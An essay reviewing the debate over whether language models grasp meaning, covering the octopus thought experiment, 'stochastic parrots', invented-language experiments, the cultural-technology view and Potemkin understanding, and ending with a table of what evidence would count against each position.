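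Bender and Koller had anticipated the slogan "meaning is use". For them, "use" is what people do with language in the real world to convey intents, and a collection of texts is only a record of it. Lupyan's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites the Turing test and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all be mistaking parroting for competent language. But GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in that test, and in Bender and Koller's thought experiment the octopus fooled A because A was willing to supply the meaning. Success on tasks where misunderstanding a word leads to a visibly wrong result would be better evidence for Lupyan's view.

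One reply to step 4 is that text carries traces of the world. Suppose a text gives the distances between many pairs of towns. A reader who has never seen a map can work out the layout of the towns from these distances, except for which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image, but still cannot point to any of the towns. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning in this sense, so the disagreement is over whether the layout counts as meaning if the reader cannot point to the towns.

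How much a text reveals about meaning is partly a mathematical question. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) studies a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value, as a programmer's test does. If every expression always has the same value, the learner can reproduce all the equality relations. If values change with context, as a variable's value does, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. These results are about formal languages and may not apply directly to English, which also has sentences that describe their own context.

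Step 3 no longer describes the leading models, which also train on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they wrote passed its tests. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not cover training data that goes beyond form, and that a model could conceivably learn some meaning from such data. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program does, and is then asked to state a program's output. The request is unfair, as they intend it to be. A model that runs programs and trains on the results does have such examples.

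*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that pictures do not help a model connect its symbols to the world, because they reach the model as encoded data, just as text does. It cites a finding that models trained on images differ from people in how they judge what can be done with an object. The finding is about the models of 2024, and better training could change it. The paper's broader claim is that no system without experience can connect its symbols to the world, whatever sensors and limbs it has. This claim rules out machines in advance, so no improvement in their behaviour could count against it.

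### Stochastic parrots

The position got its nickname from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), where "stochastic" means random. The paper describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". It adds that a model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Much of the paper is about other dangers of large models, including their energy use and the biases in huge collections of web text.

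All of this is true of an order-2 Markov generator. For a neural model, "stitching together" is a claim about how the model produces text, while the lack of intent concerns whether anyone means anything by that text. Evidence that the model does not stitch text together would therefore not show that anyone means anything by its output.

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the 2021 paper's four writers, both published clarifications in 2026. Mitchell titled hers "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 phrase applied to language models, whereas people now use "AI" for whole products that include search engines and other programs. In January, Bender (2026) had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, which would leave "AI is a stochastic parrot" without a definite subject.

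The artist and writer Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, draws on Mitchell's post to read the 2021 passage line by line. On this reading, the passage describes what the generated text is grounded in, not the whole system around the model. A model that looks up a live timetable becomes more useful, but it still receives the state of the train as text. Salvaggio has most trouble accepting the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, since companies use human feedback to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader.

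Bender has sometimes claimed more than this. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. As a claim about accuracy, this is false, since chance cannot explain GPT-3's three-digit sums, let alone a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She may have meant that nothing in the system aims at the truth, which would be a claim about intent.

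Many people take the phrase to mean that superficial patterns, such as which words occur together, explain everything a model does. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this strong reading with invented languages. In one experiment, they gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely echo the prompt, the two stories should have about the same share of rare pairs. The table gives the median share over 50 stories for each prompt.

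| Model | No list, ordinary story | List, ordinary story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama, trained only to predict text | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three models treated the same list differently depending on the task in the prompt. An order-2 generator cannot do this, because only the last two words of a prompt affect its output.

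Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have copied their answers. For the hardest tasks, which involved translating into an invented language, they tried to predict the answers from n-gram counts in large training collections. The counts gave a correct next token for only one of 12 prompt versions.

This refutes the strong version for the models that followed the rules. Llama is the closest of them to Bender and Koller's octopus, and its use of the rare pairs did not differ reliably between the second and third conditions. It did better on other tasks, including one of the translations, where its answers were closer to the correct ones than random strings were. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models use the content of an instruction, and they explicitly do not claim that these models understand it as people do.

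### A library catalogue or an agent

Shalizi, the statistician who calls language models Markov models, also objects to treating them as minds. In 2025 he, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans published "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" in *Science*. A cultural technology, such as writing or printing, changes how people pass ideas to one another. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application. The chatbot connects the applicant with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier applications, much as a library's card catalogue connects a reader with other people's books.

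The Science paper claims that people should not view large models "primarily" as agents. This is advice about which comparison is most useful, and it is compatible with a model that solves hard problems. Shalizi goes much further in his own post, for which he takes sole responsibility. He writes that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they do not reason or plan. In his view, telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, and the models lack even the kind of goal that a thermostat has.

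A coding agent runs a program's tests, reads the error messages and changes the code until the tests pass, so it corrects its course much as a thermostat does. The goal may belong to the person who wrote the tests, but a thermostat's target temperature also comes from its owner. If the thermostat has a goal, it is hard to see why the coding agent has none. A defender of Shalizi's view could still say that the whole loop has the goal and the model alone does not.

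*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that reasoning is a behaviour, which a system can learn by imitating people who reason successfully and then refining the process, so models that work through a problem in steps are no longer "mere" parrots. The two sides could agree on everything they observe as a model works out a proof and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

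### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers can make some progress without settling what meaning is. A person who understands what a haiku is should be able to recognise one and write one, as well as define it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is also true of language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

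Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work for people. They use the example of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string that might count as a haiku a 1 if it is one and a 0 if not, and one interpretation, f*, is correct. In practice, people misunderstand haikus in only a few regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every interpretation that a person is likely to hold except f*. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but its f differs from f*.

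In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Each model then did tasks that used the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
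| Edit a text so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled the first rate so that 1 stands for guessing, which makes it double the share of wrong answers. The paper describes this rescaling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, and its note on the results mentions only the classification task, so the 40 per cent figures should not be halved. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three columns and suggests that they may have rescaled to get bigger numbers.

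The post's other objections are more serious. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. The study also didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large their gap would be, though the post's guess is that it would be smaller than the models'. Some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias, if any, these examples show.

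Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about definitions with a further analysis, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that met this requirement gave only modestly more reliable answers afterwards. The researchers also asked models to write an example or counterexample of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. The two responses conflicted about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, in which each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues count every disagreement in that test as a misunderstanding, although a person who understands a concept can also make mistakes.

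All the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates are out of date. Its method would still detect a model that recites definitions, which an order-2 generator can do if its sample text contains them.

### What would count against each position

Evidence cannot support a position if no observation could make someone give it up. It also helps to know whether the position puts an order-2 Markov generator in the same class as a current language model.

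| Position | What would count against it | Generator and current model |
|---|---|---|
| A system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning | No test result, if a success can always be put down to something other than understanding | The same class, unless the current model also learns from images or results |
| A text-only system will sooner or later give itself away | A text-only model that handles new requests as well as people do, however unusual they are | Different, because the generator fails much sooner |
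| Superficial word patterns explain all the output | A model that follows an invented rule against those patterns, which Zimmerman and colleagues found | The same class |
| A model is a cultural technology and has no goals | A model that pursues the same goal after its prompt and surroundings change | The same class |
| Competent use of language is understanding | Good conversation from a system that fails when it has to act on the words | Different |
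| Correct definitions do not show understanding in a model | Evidence that models misapply concepts they can define no more often than people do | The same on definitions, different on applying them |

The field "remains deeply divided", according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some of the disagreement is about what to call understanding, which no experiment would settle. It may be true that neither a Markov-chain generator nor a current model means anything by its output, but that doesn't help predict which of them will add two numbers correctly. People rely on pocket calculators without supposing that they mean anything, and people can be wrong even when they mean what they say.

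Intent does matter for responsibility. A tax adviser who tells a client that either sale date is safe has vouched for that answer, and the client can hold the adviser responsible. An AI agent gave Anna the same answer about her condo just as confidently, but nobody had vouched for it.
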